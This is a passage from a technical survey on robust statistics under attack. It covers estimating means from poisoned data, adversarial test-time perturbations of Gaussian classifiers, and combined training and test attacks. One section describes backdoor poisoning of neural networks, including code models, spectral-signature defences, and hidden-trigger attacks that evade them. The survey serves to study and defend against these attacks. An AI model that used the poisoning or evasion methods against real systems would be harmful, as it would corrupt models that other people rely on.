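The last factor equals Δ² plus the variance of Z − Y, and the variance of a difference is at most (σ + σ)² = 4σ². Hence Δ² ≤ ε(4σ² + Δ²), and solving for Δ gives the bound. The bound extends to many dimensions because the analyst can apply it along the line that joins the two means, and projecting onto a line never increases the total variation distance.

For ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, the bound is 0.46, regardless of the dimension d. This suggests an estimator that alters at most 5 per cent of the received points so that the variance is at most about 1 in every direction, then averages the result. Such a repair always exists, because undoing the attack would meet these conditions. The repaired data and the original clean data each differ from the received data in at most 5 per cent of the points, so they differ from each other in at most 10 per cent. With 0.1 in place of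 0.05, the bound implies that their averages are within about 0.7 of each other. But the number of ways to choose 50,000 points out of a million has more than 86,000 digits, so no computer could try them all.

No estimator can guarantee an error below order √ε if the analyst knows only that the variance is bounded, or below order ε if the data are Gaussian. These one-dimensional limits also apply in many dimensions because an attacker can tamper with only one coordinate.

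Stronger assumptions about the tails give intermediate rates. Diakonikolas and Kane put the limit at order ε^(1−1/k) when the k-th moment around the mean is bounded. With k = 4 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.11, ignoring constants, compared with 0.22 for bounded variance.

### The filter

Earlier efficient methods tolerated only a share of corrupted data that shrank as the dimension d grew. Two papers from 2016 gave the first efficient algorithms whose error grows little or not at all with d. The error of Lai and colleagues' algorithm grows slightly with d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, removed the dependence entirely.

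Diakonikolas and colleagues observed that a few forged points can move the average far only if many of them lie far out in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. Their filter looks for this excess variance.

1. Compute the average m and the covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction. Ignoring sampling noise, m = μ + v.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance, which is a standard and fast calculation. Along v the genuine points contribute 0.95, and the gap between the two groups contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 19, for a total of 19.95. In clean data of this size, chance alone would raise the greatest variance to only about 1.04.
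3. Measure how far each point lies from m along v. The genuine points scatter around −1 with standard deviation 1, and the forgeries all lie at +19.
4. Remove points that lie far out. A cutoff anywhere between 7 and 18 removes all 50,000 forgeries and almost certainly no genuine point.
5. Start again with the remaining points. The greatest variance is now about 1.04, so the filter stops and returns their average, which is off by about 0.02.

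When the two groups overlap, no cutoff separates them, so the filter has to discard some genuine points too. One safe rule is to remove points at random, with probabilities proportional to their squared distances from m along v. In the example, the squared distances of the forgeries add up to 50,000 × 19² = 18.05 million. Those of the genuine points average 2 (a variance of 1, plus 1² because m has shifted by 1), for a total of 1.9 million. The rule therefore removes about 9.5 forgeries for every genuine point.

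A similar calculation covers any attack with ε = 0.05. Let λ be the greatest variance, so that the squares average λ over all the points. If m has moved by s from the centre of the genuine points, the centres of the two groups are s/0.05 apart, which contributes 0.95s²/0.05 to the variance. Since this cannot exceed λ, 0.95s² is at most 0.05λ. The genuine points contribute at most 0.95 × (1.04 + s²) to the average square, and therefore at most 0.99 + 0.05λ. This is less than half of λ whenever λ is above 2.2. Until the variance falls to that level, each removal is more likely to take out a forged point than a genuine one, and the filter should remove fewer than 50,000 genuine points.

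Lai and colleagues point out that an attacker can place a few forgeries far out on both sides of the centre as decoys. These create a large variance without moving the average, so the direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the direction in which the other forgeries shift the average. Suppose 5,000 forgeries lie at distance 20 from μ along one line, half on each side, and the other 45,000 lie 6 from μ in a direction at right angles to that line. The variance is 2.95 along the line of decoys and about 2.5 in the direction of the shift. The filter first removes most of the decoys and detects the shift on a later pass.

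Lai and colleagues handle decoys by repeatedly halving the dimension. After they discard points much farther than 20 from the centre, the forgeries can add only about 0.05 × 20² = 20 to the sum of the variances over 400 perpendicular directions. If the directions are sorted by variance, the forgeries can add at most about 20/200 = 0.1 to the variance of each direction in the lower half. The ordinary average in that half is off by no more than about 0.07. The algorithm keeps that average, repeats the procedure on the upper half and finishes with a median in the last dimension. About nine halvings reduce 400 dimensions to one, and because the errors are at right angles, they combine to roughly 0.07 × √9, or 0.2. The number of halvings grows like log d, which explains the factor √log d in their guarantee. Their program handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

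If the analyst relies only on variances and stops at a variance of 2.2, forgeries about 5.1 from μ remain and move the average by 0.26, in line with the order √ε. The analyst can do better with Gaussian data. Fewer than one point in a million should fall that far out on one side, so 50,000 points there are conspicuous. Bahng and Zhang state that an efficient algorithm can reach an error of order ε for Gaussian data. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee. When both mean and covariance are unknown, they recover the distribution to within a total variation distance of order ε(log(1/ε))^(3/2). They also cite later evidence that efficient algorithms cannot improve on their errors by more than a constant factor.

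Vepakomma describes a version of the filter that gradually lowers the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds suitable weights by convex programming, a family of efficient optimisation methods. All these versions rely on a condition that the analyst can check without knowing μ. If no direction has a large variance, the average cannot be far from μ.

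### Resilience

The filter can remove some genuine points without much harm because deleting a small share of a well-behaved distribution hardly changes its mean. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) builds a general theory on this property. A distribution is resilient with constants ρ and ε if deleting a share ε of it moves its mean by at most ρ, whichever part is deleted. For N(μ, I) and ε = 0.05, the worst deletion removes the most extreme 5 per cent in one direction and moves the mean by 0.11. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the mean can move by up to √(0.05/0.95), or 0.23.

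Resilience limits how far an attacker can shift the estimated mean. If two distributions lie within total variation distance ε, deleting at most a fraction ε of either one leaves the same distribution, their overlap. When both are resilient, each mean lies within ρ of the overlap's mean, so the two means are at most 2ρ apart. With bounded variance, this gives 2 × 0.23 = 0.46, the same bound as before, but without pairing points. An analyst can therefore report the mean of the resilient distribution closest to the received data. That distribution lies within 2ε of the clean one, so the error is at most twice the resilience constant for deletions of 2ε.

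Diakonikolas and Kane show that a condition of this kind is close to necessary. Suppose deleting a share 2ε of the clean distribution can move its mean by η, and what remains is also a possible clean distribution. An attacker who can corrupt a share ε of the data can then make the two distributions look identical, so every estimator has an error of at least η/2 on one of them.

The analyst has only a finite list of points, and the total variation distance between such a list and a continuous distribution is always 1. Zhu and colleagues replace it with a coarser distance that compares only the share of each distribution on one side of a plane. These shares also determine Tukey depth. Their random variation is of order √(d/n), and the analyst can add this amount to the corruption budget. The paper also defines a counterpart of resilience for corruption that moves every point slightly.

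These methods fail once the attacker controls half of the data, because the forged data can imitate a second clean distribution with a different mean. Bahng and Zhang note that an algorithm can still return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the true mean. The list has length of order 1/(1 − ε), and a single trustworthy data point can be enough to choose from it.

### What the attacker gains by seeing the sample

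Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their guarantees for an attacker who inspects the whole sample before corrupting it. An oblivious attacker must choose the corruption before the sample is drawn. Estimating a mean in d dimensions to accuracy α requires a sample of order d/α² against either attacker, and a sample of that order is enough, even though the oblivious attacker seems much weaker. Researchers came to assume that the difference between the two attackers also hardly matters in the rest of robust statistics.

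Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found an exception. Instead of estimating μ, the analyst only has to decide whether the data come from N(0, I) or from N(μ, I) with μ at least α away from 0. Without corruption, it is enough to check whether the sample average is unusually long, and this takes only about √d/α² observations. An attacker who sees the sample raises the requirement to about

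max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴),

while for an oblivious attacker it is about

max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)).

For a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 100,000 observations without an attacker, about 215,000 against an oblivious one and a million against one who sees the sample. Estimating the mean would take 100 million. (All four figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

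The gap arises because the test relies on the length of a sum. An attacker who knows the genuine points can line up the forgeries with their sum and so add a lot to its length. In high dimensions, forgeries chosen in advance are almost certain to be nearly at right angles to that sum, so they add much less. Keeping the training data secret could therefore partly defend against poisoning, but the test that benefits from secrecy is too slow to run. Canonne and colleagues give evidence that every computationally efficient test needs the larger sample even against an oblivious attacker.

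*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) studies how much secrecy can help in general. Any algorithm that uses n observations and withstands an oblivious attacker can be made to perform almost as well against an attacker who saw everything. The analyst collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on n observations picked from it at random. The larger sample has to grow at most like n⁴ times the squared logarithm of the number of values the attacker can substitute for an observation. This settles the question in theory, but n⁴ is already a trillion for n = 1,000.

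Some increase in sample size is unavoidable when the attacker sees the sample. Suppose data are drawn uniformly from an unknown subset of a million items, and the analyst wants to estimate the subset's rough size. Blanc and Valiant show that about a thousand observations are enough against an oblivious attacker who deletes data, but about a million are necessary if the attacker sees the sample. (Both figures again leave out logarithms.) The analyst can estimate the subset's size from repeated items in a small sample, but an attacker who sees the repeats can delete them.

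On an infinite domain, the gap between the sample sizes needed against oblivious and adaptive attackers can be infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a family of distributions that an analyst can learn when an oblivious attacker adds points, but cannot learn from a sample of any size when the attacker sees the data first. Blanc and Valiant's theorem does not apply because the attacker can choose among infinitely many values. Lechner, Bie and Kamath call the family "somewhat contrived", so we can infer little from it about everyday estimation problems.

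The two attackers are nearly equal in strength when the analyst only has to choose which of two fixed distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that a sample large enough against an oblivious attacker who controls a share of, say, 1.01ε of the data is also large enough, up to a constant factor, against one who sees the data and controls a share ε. The extra 1 per cent can matter, because for some pairs of distributions a tiny increase in ε makes the required sample many times larger, and a test tuned to a slightly too small ε can end up no better than guessing.

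### Filtering a neural network's representations

The filter works poorly on raw pixels, since the variance of pixel values has little to do with what a picture shows. A trained neural network converts each picture into a representation, a list of numbers from one of its late layers, and pictures with similar content have representations that are close together. Tran, Li and Madry found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that backdoor attacks often leave a trace in the covariance of these representations.

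*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the procedure and applies it to models of computer code. The analyst first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the analyst then subtracts the average representation of the examples with that label from each of their representations, finds the direction in which the results vary most, and removes the examples that lie farthest out along it. Finally, the analyst trains a new network on the remaining data.

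Tran and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. As few as 250 corrupted examples made a network misclassify more than 90 per cent of the test pictures that contained the trigger. The defence often removed all the corrupted examples. After retraining, the network's error rate on pictures with the trigger was within 1 per cent of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

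These results are experimental, and the filter's proof does not cover them. The proof requires that the attacker change at most a share ε of the points the filter examines and that the remaining points have bounded variance. But the network learned its representations from the poisoned data, so corrupting 5 per cent of the pictures may change the representations of all of them, including the genuine ones. The attacker can try to choose examples that make the network place forged and genuine pictures in the same region, where no direction separates them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an attack with little separation between the two groups, and in most of its tests the spectral defence found none of the poisoned pictures. Bahng and Zhang call defence against attacks that distort the representation an open problem.

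## Telling two Gaussian groups apart when the test point can be moved

An analyst can turn an estimated mean into a classifier, as the fishery did with its average fish weights. For example, two equally common groups in 400 dimensions might follow N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), with every coordinate of μ equal to 0.1. The length of μ is 0.1 × √400 = 2, so the two centres are 4 apart. The analyst has to decide which group a new point x came from.

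### Five per cent forged examples

The best rule for an analyst who knows μ is to add up the 400 coordinates of x and check the sign. In the first group the sum has mean 40 and standard deviation 20, so it is negative only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. This happens with probability Φ(−2), or 2.28 per cent, where Φ(t) is again the share of the bell curve to the left of t. The second group has the same error rate by symmetry.

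If μ is unknown, the analyst can multiply each training point by its label, +1 or −1, so that all the points are draws from N(μ, I), and then estimate their mean. Given an estimate w, the rule assigns x to the first group if ⟨w, x⟩ is positive. The rule's clean error depends only on the angle γ between w and μ, and equals Φ(−2 cos γ).

If an attacker controls 5 per cent of a very large training set, robust estimates of the mean differ from μ by roughly 0.13 to 0.26, depending on the method and on what the attacker sees. An error of 0.13 tilts w by at most the angle whose sine is 0.13/2 = 0.065. The cosine of that angle is 0.9979, so the clean error rises to at most Φ(−1.996), or 2.30 per cent. An error of 0.26 would raise it to at most 2.37 per cent, which is still less than a tenth of a percentage point above the clean error without poisoning.

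The plain average lacks this protection. If the forged points lie 76 from the origin in the direction opposite to μ, they contribute −0.05 × 76 = −3.8 to the average along μ, while the genuine points contribute 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The average then points in the opposite direction to μ, and the rule misclassifies 97.7 per cent of clean inputs.

### Moving every coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation

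Now leave the training data clean, and let the attacker move each coordinate of the test point by up to δ_test. For a point from the first group, the attacker lowers every coordinate, which lowers the sum by 400δ_test. The robust loss, counted as the share of errors, becomes

Φ(−(40 − 400δ_test)/20) = Φ(−(2 − 20δ_test)).

This error rate is 15.9 per cent at δ_test = 0.05 and 50 per cent at δ_test = 0.1, although a move of 0.1 is only a tenth of a coordinate's standard deviation.

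At δ_test = 0.1, the attacker can subtract 0.1 from every coordinate of each point in the first group and add 0.1 to every coordinate of each point in the second. Both groups then follow N(0, I), so the altered point carries no information about its origin. Even an analyst who has almost neutralised the poisoning with a robust estimate can only guess which group the point came from, and neither knowing μ exactly nor using a more sophisticated rule would help.

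Random changes of the same size barely raise the error. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the moves mostly cancel, and the error rises only from 2.28 to 2.33 per cent. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) work out this contrast for linear rules on pictures with 3,072 numbers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If random noise with a typical length of 5.54 causes errors 1 per cent of the time, a well-chosen change of length 0.23 is enough to cause one. They also measured the distance to the nearest error they could find for several neural networks, and for most test pictures it was close to the distance expected for a linear rule.

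The calculation extends to any linear rule and any μ. Moving each coordinate against the sign of its weight lowers ⟨w, x⟩ by δ_test times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The robust loss is therefore

Φ(−(⟨w, μ⟩ − δ_test‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂),

where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that no classifier beats the best linear one for two such groups. They pair points from opposite groups. If an attacker can move both members of a pair to the same place, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. When the attacker can move each coordinate by up to δ_test, the most damaging strategy shifts each coordinate of the two centres towards zero by δ_test, or all the way to zero if it is already within δ_test of zero. The smallest possible robust loss is the clean error for the shifted groups.

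Clean error does not predict this loss well. If one coordinate of μ is 2 and the rest are 0, the clean error is again 2.28 per cent, but moves of 0.1 raise it only to Φ(−1.9), or 2.9 per cent. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) use a similar pair of problems in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* to argue that the separation remaining after the attack must replace the usual measure of separation between groups.

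The best rule can also change with the attacker's budget. Let the first coordinate of μ be 1.6 and the other 399 be 0.06, so that its length is still 2. For δ_test = 0.1:

| Rule | Clean error | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight every coordinate in proportion to μ | 2.3% | 23.5% |
| Use only the first coordinate | 5.5% | 6.7% |

The 399 faint coordinates improve clean accuracy, but the attacker can reverse the evidence in each one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives the general form of the best linear rule. Its weights are the coordinates of μ, each reduced by δ_test in absolute value, with any coordinate of absolute value δ_test or less set to zero.

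### Well-separated groups, one of them rare

A classifier can also withstand altered test inputs yet fail completely under poisoning. Suppose the centres of two groups are 20 apart and one group makes up only 3 per cent of the population. If the boundary is halfway between the centres and the attacker can move a test point by up to 5, the robust loss is about Φ(−5), or three in ten million.

A training set of 10,000 examples contains about 300 from the rare group, and an attacker with ε = 0.05 can replace any 500 examples. He changes the label of each rare example to that of the common group and leaves the point itself where it was. The analyst then sees a small, distant cluster in which every point has the common label. An uncorrupted sample would look the same if the cluster really belonged to the common group. Any rule the analyst chooses therefore misclassifies at least half of the cluster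 in one of these two situations.

The weaker attacker of the mixture model, who cannot choose which examples disappear, can do the same. About 9,500 genuine examples remain, 285 of them rare, and the attacker adds 500 forgeries with the common label where the rare examples lie. The same data would arise if the cluster's true label were common and the attacker had forged 285 examples with the rare label and 215 with the common one.

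A robust mean estimate for the rare group does not help, because at least 500/785 of the cluster, or 64 per cent, is corrupted, and no such estimator withstands more than half. The damage also barely shows in overall accuracy, since a classifier that assigns everyone to the common group has a clean error of only 3 per cent but misclassifies every member of the rare group.

The test-time attacker in this example moves points a limited distance, whereas the poisoner replaces them or their labels. This difference matters because protection at test time can carry over to training when the same distance limits both attacks, as Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022) find in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness*. They do not expect the reverse to hold in general.

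### How many examples a robust rule requires

In the 400-dimensional problem with δ_test = 0.1, no robust rule exists, so neither more data nor faster computers would help. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) distinguish this case from three others in which a robust rule does exist: finding it may require too many examples, the computation may be infeasible even with enough examples, or nobody may have found the right algorithm yet.

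Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many training examples are needed. Their groups have means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough, with high probability, for a clean error of at most 1 per cent. The rule uses that example, multiplied by its label, as the weight vector w.

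One training example gives a very poor estimate of any single coordinate of θ, but classification requires only the sum of the weak evidence from all d coordinates. For a new point from the first group, ⟨w, x⟩ has mean d and standard deviation about σ²√d, which is smaller than d when σ is small compared with d^(1/4). With a million coordinates and σ = 20, the clean error after one example is about 0.6 per cent.

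To withstand moves of up to δ_test in every coordinate, for δ_test no larger than 1/4, a learner needs more. Leaving out constants, Schmidt and colleagues show that the required number n lies between

δ_test²√d / log d and δ_test²√d.

The proof of the lower bound assumes that θ is drawn at random from N(0, I). After n examples, the learner's best guess of θ is z, the average of the labelled examples shrunk towards zero. As far as the learner can tell, the next point from the first group comes from a Gaussian centred at z, and the next point from the second group comes from an equally wide Gaussian centred at −z. If no coordinate of z exceeds δ_test in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from points in the first group and add it to points in the second. The two Gaussians then coincide, so the learner can only guess.

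A typical coordinate of z has size √(n/(n + σ²)). With one example and σ = 20, that size is 0.05, and the largest of a million such coordinates is about 0.25. An attacker with δ_test = 0.25 can therefore remove nearly all the information the learner has, including the evidence that gave it a clean error of 0.6 per cent. The logarithm in the lower bound comes from this largest coordinate. The same shift works against every learning algorithm and on every point of a group, so more computing power would not help.

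Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the two bounds for random θ with an exact formula for the smallest loss that any learner can achieve after n examples. For a million coordinates, σ = 20 and δ_test = 0.25, it gives:

| Training examples | Smallest achievable robust loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 14 | 1% |

With 100 million coordinates and σ = 63, which keeps the noise at the same level relative to d^(1/4), the learner needs about 67 examples for a loss of 1 per cent. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the dimension, but in this range it grows somewhat more slowly than √d and remains modest. The original 400-dimensional problem is too noisy for Schmidt and colleagues' one-example result to apply. In their units it has σ = 10, and a rule built from one example would have a clean error of about 42 per cent.

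The gap also depends on the type of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the group's pattern slightly more often than not. Rounding every coordinate of the test point back to +1 or −1 undoes any move smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Without rounding, linear rules still need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Adding a rounding step to a neural network also greatly reduced the number of training pictures it needed for robustness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white. The step made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

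### Sharper rates for the Gaussian problem

Bubeck and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of examples needed that applies far beyond Gaussian groups. The learner tests each candidate rule on the training examples under the worst permitted alteration and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound essentially involves 2ᵈ possible distributions, so about d examples are enough, although checking 2ᵈ candidates is infeasible for large d. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason classifiers are vulnerable.

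Dan and colleagues found a limitation in Schmidt and colleagues' averaging rule. As the sample grows, the rule's weights approach μ, which is the best choice for clean data but often a bad one under attack. In the example with one coordinate of 1.6 and 399 of 0.06, its robust loss would settle at 23.5 per cent however large the sample, although 6.7 per cent is achievable.

Their own method estimates the mean and the covariance, calculates the shift that would bring the two estimated groups closest together, and subtracts it before choosing the weights. The excess over the smallest possible robust loss shrinks in proportion to d/n, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Ordinary classification has the same rate when the groups start as close together as the attacker can bring them. In the 400-dimensional problem, δ_test = 0.05 reduces the distance from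 each centre to the boundary from 2 to 1. The leading factor in Dan and colleagues' formula then makes the excess error at a given sample size about 4.5 times as large.

### Results without a Gaussian model

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, drop the assumption that the groups are Gaussian. They let the probability of belonging to the first group vary with the input, and restrict only how abruptly it varies and how many inputs have a probability close to one half. Without an attack, the best rule puts its boundary where this probability crosses one half. The paper shows that a rule's error under attack exceeds the best clean error by at least half, and at most all, of the sum of two quantities: the rule's excess error without an attack, and the probability that an input lies close enough to the rule's boundary for the attacker to push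 it across.

Their best achievable rate has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that depends only on δ_test. The second part is the error the attack adds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. The following rates assume that the share of inputs whose probability of belonging to a given group lies within t of one half is at most proportional to t. If that probability changes at most in proportion to distance, the added error in the worst case is proportional to δ_test. If it can change as fast as the square root of distance, the added error grows like δ_test^(2/3). Leaving out constants, this is about 0.046 instead of 0.01 when δ_test = 0.01.

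The attack adds more error in the rougher case because the boundary between the groups can be more convoluted. Suppose the second group is more common in a small region, and the first is more common everywhere around it. A classifier that assigns the region to the second group lets the attacker change its answer by moving inputs across the region's boundary, while one that assigns it to the first group misclassifies most inputs there even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues' rule smooths over wider regions as the attack radius δ_test grows. In the case where the added error is proportional to δ_test, a radius of 0.01 requires smoothing over a width of order 0.1.

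A theorem from September 2026 seems at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. The theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning concerns how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best rule in a given class, whatever distribution the data follow. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* proves that requiring robustness to test perturbations raises this number by at most a constant factor, even for the worst choice of permitted perturbations.

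The two results differ in which distributions they cover and how they measure success. A PAC guarantee has to cover the hardest distribution, which for linear rules in d dimensions takes a number of examples proportional to d even without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution that is exceptionally easy when the test data are clean. It then requires one example, and robustness raises this to roughly √d, still well below d. The PAC theorem also measures success against the best robust rule in the class, so in the 400-dimensional problem with δ_test = 0.1 it would guarantee only a loss close to 50 per cent.

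The number of examples needed also depends on the learning method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a learner who minimises the worst-case loss on the training sample can need arbitrarily many more examples than an ordinary learner. The PAC theorem avoids this problem because it leaves the choice of method open. The 2025 work instead weakens the goal by requiring a rule to withstand all but a small share of the permitted perturbations. For some classes of rules, this reduces the required sample size to that of ordinary learning, even when the share is tiny. An attacker who can search for the remaining perturbations would still succeed, so the weaker goal suits random disturbances better than deliberate evasion.

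### When computation is the obstacle

Sometimes a robust rule exists and a modest sample contains enough information to identify it, but no feasible calculation can find it. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes an example by Bubeck and others that uses a pseudorandom generator. This is a procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness.

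1. Each input in the first group is a 0 followed by an output of the generator. Each input in the second group is a 1 followed by a truly random string.
2. A learner who reads the first digit classifies clean inputs perfectly.
3. The attacker sets the first digit to 0. The learner now has to distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which is infeasible by design.
4. The generator has a secret key that makes the distinction easy, so an efficient robust rule exists. The training examples do not reveal the key in any usable way.

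Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the efficient rule in this example tolerates only a small, fixed number of altered digits. By adding error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a damaged message, they built tasks with an efficient rule that withstands changes to one eighth of the digits but is still infeasible to learn. This construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also built tasks in which robust rules exist but all take too long to run, so knowing one would not help the learner.

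Bubeck and colleagues' 2018 result concerns points in ordinary d-dimensional space and does not rely on cryptography. It applies to statistical-query algorithms, which can ask for the average of any function over the data and receive an answer with a small error. Many standard methods work this way, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that a simple linear rule solves on clean data. A polynomial number of examples contains enough information to find a robust rule, but a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries in d to find one that withstands even small perturbations. The construction hides two well-separated distributions in a few randomly chosen directions and makes each resemble a Gaussian so closely that simple averages give almost no information about them.

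It is doubtful whether such tasks occur outside deliberately built examples. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse, that any task with an efficient robust rule that is infeasible to learn, in their sense, yields a one-way function and, under further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if sorting natural images gave rise to cryptography, and suggest that the right algorithm for such tasks may not have been found yet. But their definition of "infeasible to learn" requires one efficient attacker who defeats every efficient learner, so a natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without producing any cryptography.

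Computational limits could also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) compares this to encryption, which an attacker with unlimited computing power could break. A classifier might likewise be safe in practice if damaging alterations exist but take too long to find.

For linear rules on well-behaved data, robustness need not add much to the computing time. The best earlier algorithm for learning a nearly optimal linear rule from noisy data outputs a more complicated, polynomial-based rule instead. Some such rules have boundaries so convoluted that a constant share of inputs lies close to them. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm that controls both the clean error and the share of inputs near the boundary, for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. It takes about as long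 as the earlier algorithm. To come within τ of the best clean error, it needs on the order of d^(1/τ²) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and statistical-query algorithms cannot do much better even without an attacker. At τ = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) extends this approach beyond linear rules. Its algorithm competes with the best rule among those that have few inputs near their boundary at every scale. The share of inputs near the learned rule's boundary exceeds the permitted share by at most a constant factor.

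## Mean estimation and linear regression under both attacks at once

A scale that reads half a kilogram too high during training data collection will probably still read too high when someone uses the estimate. An attacker may also have access at both stages. In 2022 Awasthi and colleagues proposed a definition that covers both, with one budget for changes to the training sample and another for changes to the test input.

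### The joint definition

The learner receives a sample from a distribution P̃ that lies within distance δ_train of the clean distribution P, and returns a rule h. Its score is the robust loss on the clean distribution,

R(P, h, δ_test) = max of E_Q[ℓ(h, z)] over all Q within distance δ_test of P.

With W∞ as the distance, this matches the earlier formula for altered test inputs. The learner meets the definition with factor 1 + α if, with probability at least two thirds, its score is at most 1 + α times the smallest robust loss of any rule in the class, plus a slack that more data can make as small as desired. The attack is pure poisoning when δ_test is zero and pure evasion when δ_train is zero.

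### Hedging around the corrupted data

Suppose one distance measures both attacks. The learner can then hedge around the training distribution as if it were clean, but over a larger radius, by choosing the rule ĥ that minimises R(P̃, h, δ_train + δ_test). Write η(r) for the smallest robust loss that any rule achieves on the clean distribution at radius r. Awasthi and colleagues prove that

R(P, ĥ, δ_test) ≤ η(2δ_train + δ_test).

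The proof applies the triangle inequality twice:

1. Every distribution within δ_test of P lies within δ_train + δ_test of P̃. The robust loss of ĥ on P is therefore at most R(P̃, ĥ, δ_train + δ_test).
2. The learner chose ĥ to minimise this last quantity, so any other rule does at least as badly around P̃. That includes h*, the best rule for P at radius 2δ_train + δ_test.
3. Every distribution within δ_train + δ_test of P̃ lies within 2δ_train + δ_test of P. The robust loss of h* around P̃ is therefore at most R(P, h*, 2δ_train + δ_test), which equals η(2δ_train + δ_test).

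So if some rule withstands evasion over a large enough radius, a learner can find a good rule from poisoned data. For example, if a classifier's boundary is far from the data, small changes cannot move a point across it, whether they happen before or after training. A later defence of image classifiers relies on the same inequality.

The bound is useful only if η grows slowly. In the 400-dimensional problem with two Gaussian groups, where every coordinate of μ is 0.1, the smallest robust loss at radius 0.02 is 5.5 per cent. If both attackers have that radius, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most η(0.06), or 21 per cent. If both have radius 0.05, the guarantee is only 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

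The same problem also shows why the converse need not hold. If the attacker moves every coordinate of every training point by up to 0.05, the clean error of the rule that averages the labelled points rises from 2.3 per cent to at most 4.2 per cent, because the attacker can only tilt the rule's weights. The same movements at test time raise the error to 15.9 per cent even if the weights are perfect.

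The theorem also assumes unlimited data and exact minimization, and it gives no bound on computing time. If an algorithm finds the minimum only approximately, its approximation factor multiplies the error bound.

The definition allows a different distance for each attack, but the theorem requires a single distance because it relies on the triangle inequality. The theorem therefore does not cover forged training records combined with slightly altered test inputs. If total variation measures both attacks, there is little need to hedge. When the loss counts errors and the attacker may replace the same share of data at both stages, the rule with the fewest errors on the corrupted data is within a factor of 4 of the best robust loss. With squared loss, every estimate has an infinite robust loss, since the attacker can move the replaced test points arbitrarily far away.

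### A normal sample with both radii at one half

Mean estimation acquires a test input when the estimate w serves as a prediction of the next observation x, with loss (x − w)². An attacker who can move x by up to δ_test pushes it directly away from w, so the error grows from |x − w| to |x − w| + δ_test. Squaring this and averaging gives the robust loss

E(x − w)² + 2δ_test·E|x − w| + δ_test².

Let the clean distribution be N(0, 1). By symmetry, the best prediction is w = 0, where the average squared error is 1 and the average absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80. With δ_test = 0.5, the smallest robust loss is therefore about 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05.

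Now let δ_train be 0.5 as well, and let the attacker add 0.5 to every training reading. The shifted readings look exactly like an uncorrupted sample from N(0.5, 1), so the analyst reports 0.5. At w = 0.5 the average squared error is 1.25 and the average absolute error is 0.90, so the robust loss is 1.25 + 0.90 + 0.25 = 2.40.

No estimator can guarantee a test error below 2.40. The same readings could have started as draws from N(0, 1) or N(1, 1), and any estimate is at least 0.5 away from one of these centres. The plain average achieves 2.40, because moving every reading by at most 0.5 moves the average by at most 0.5.

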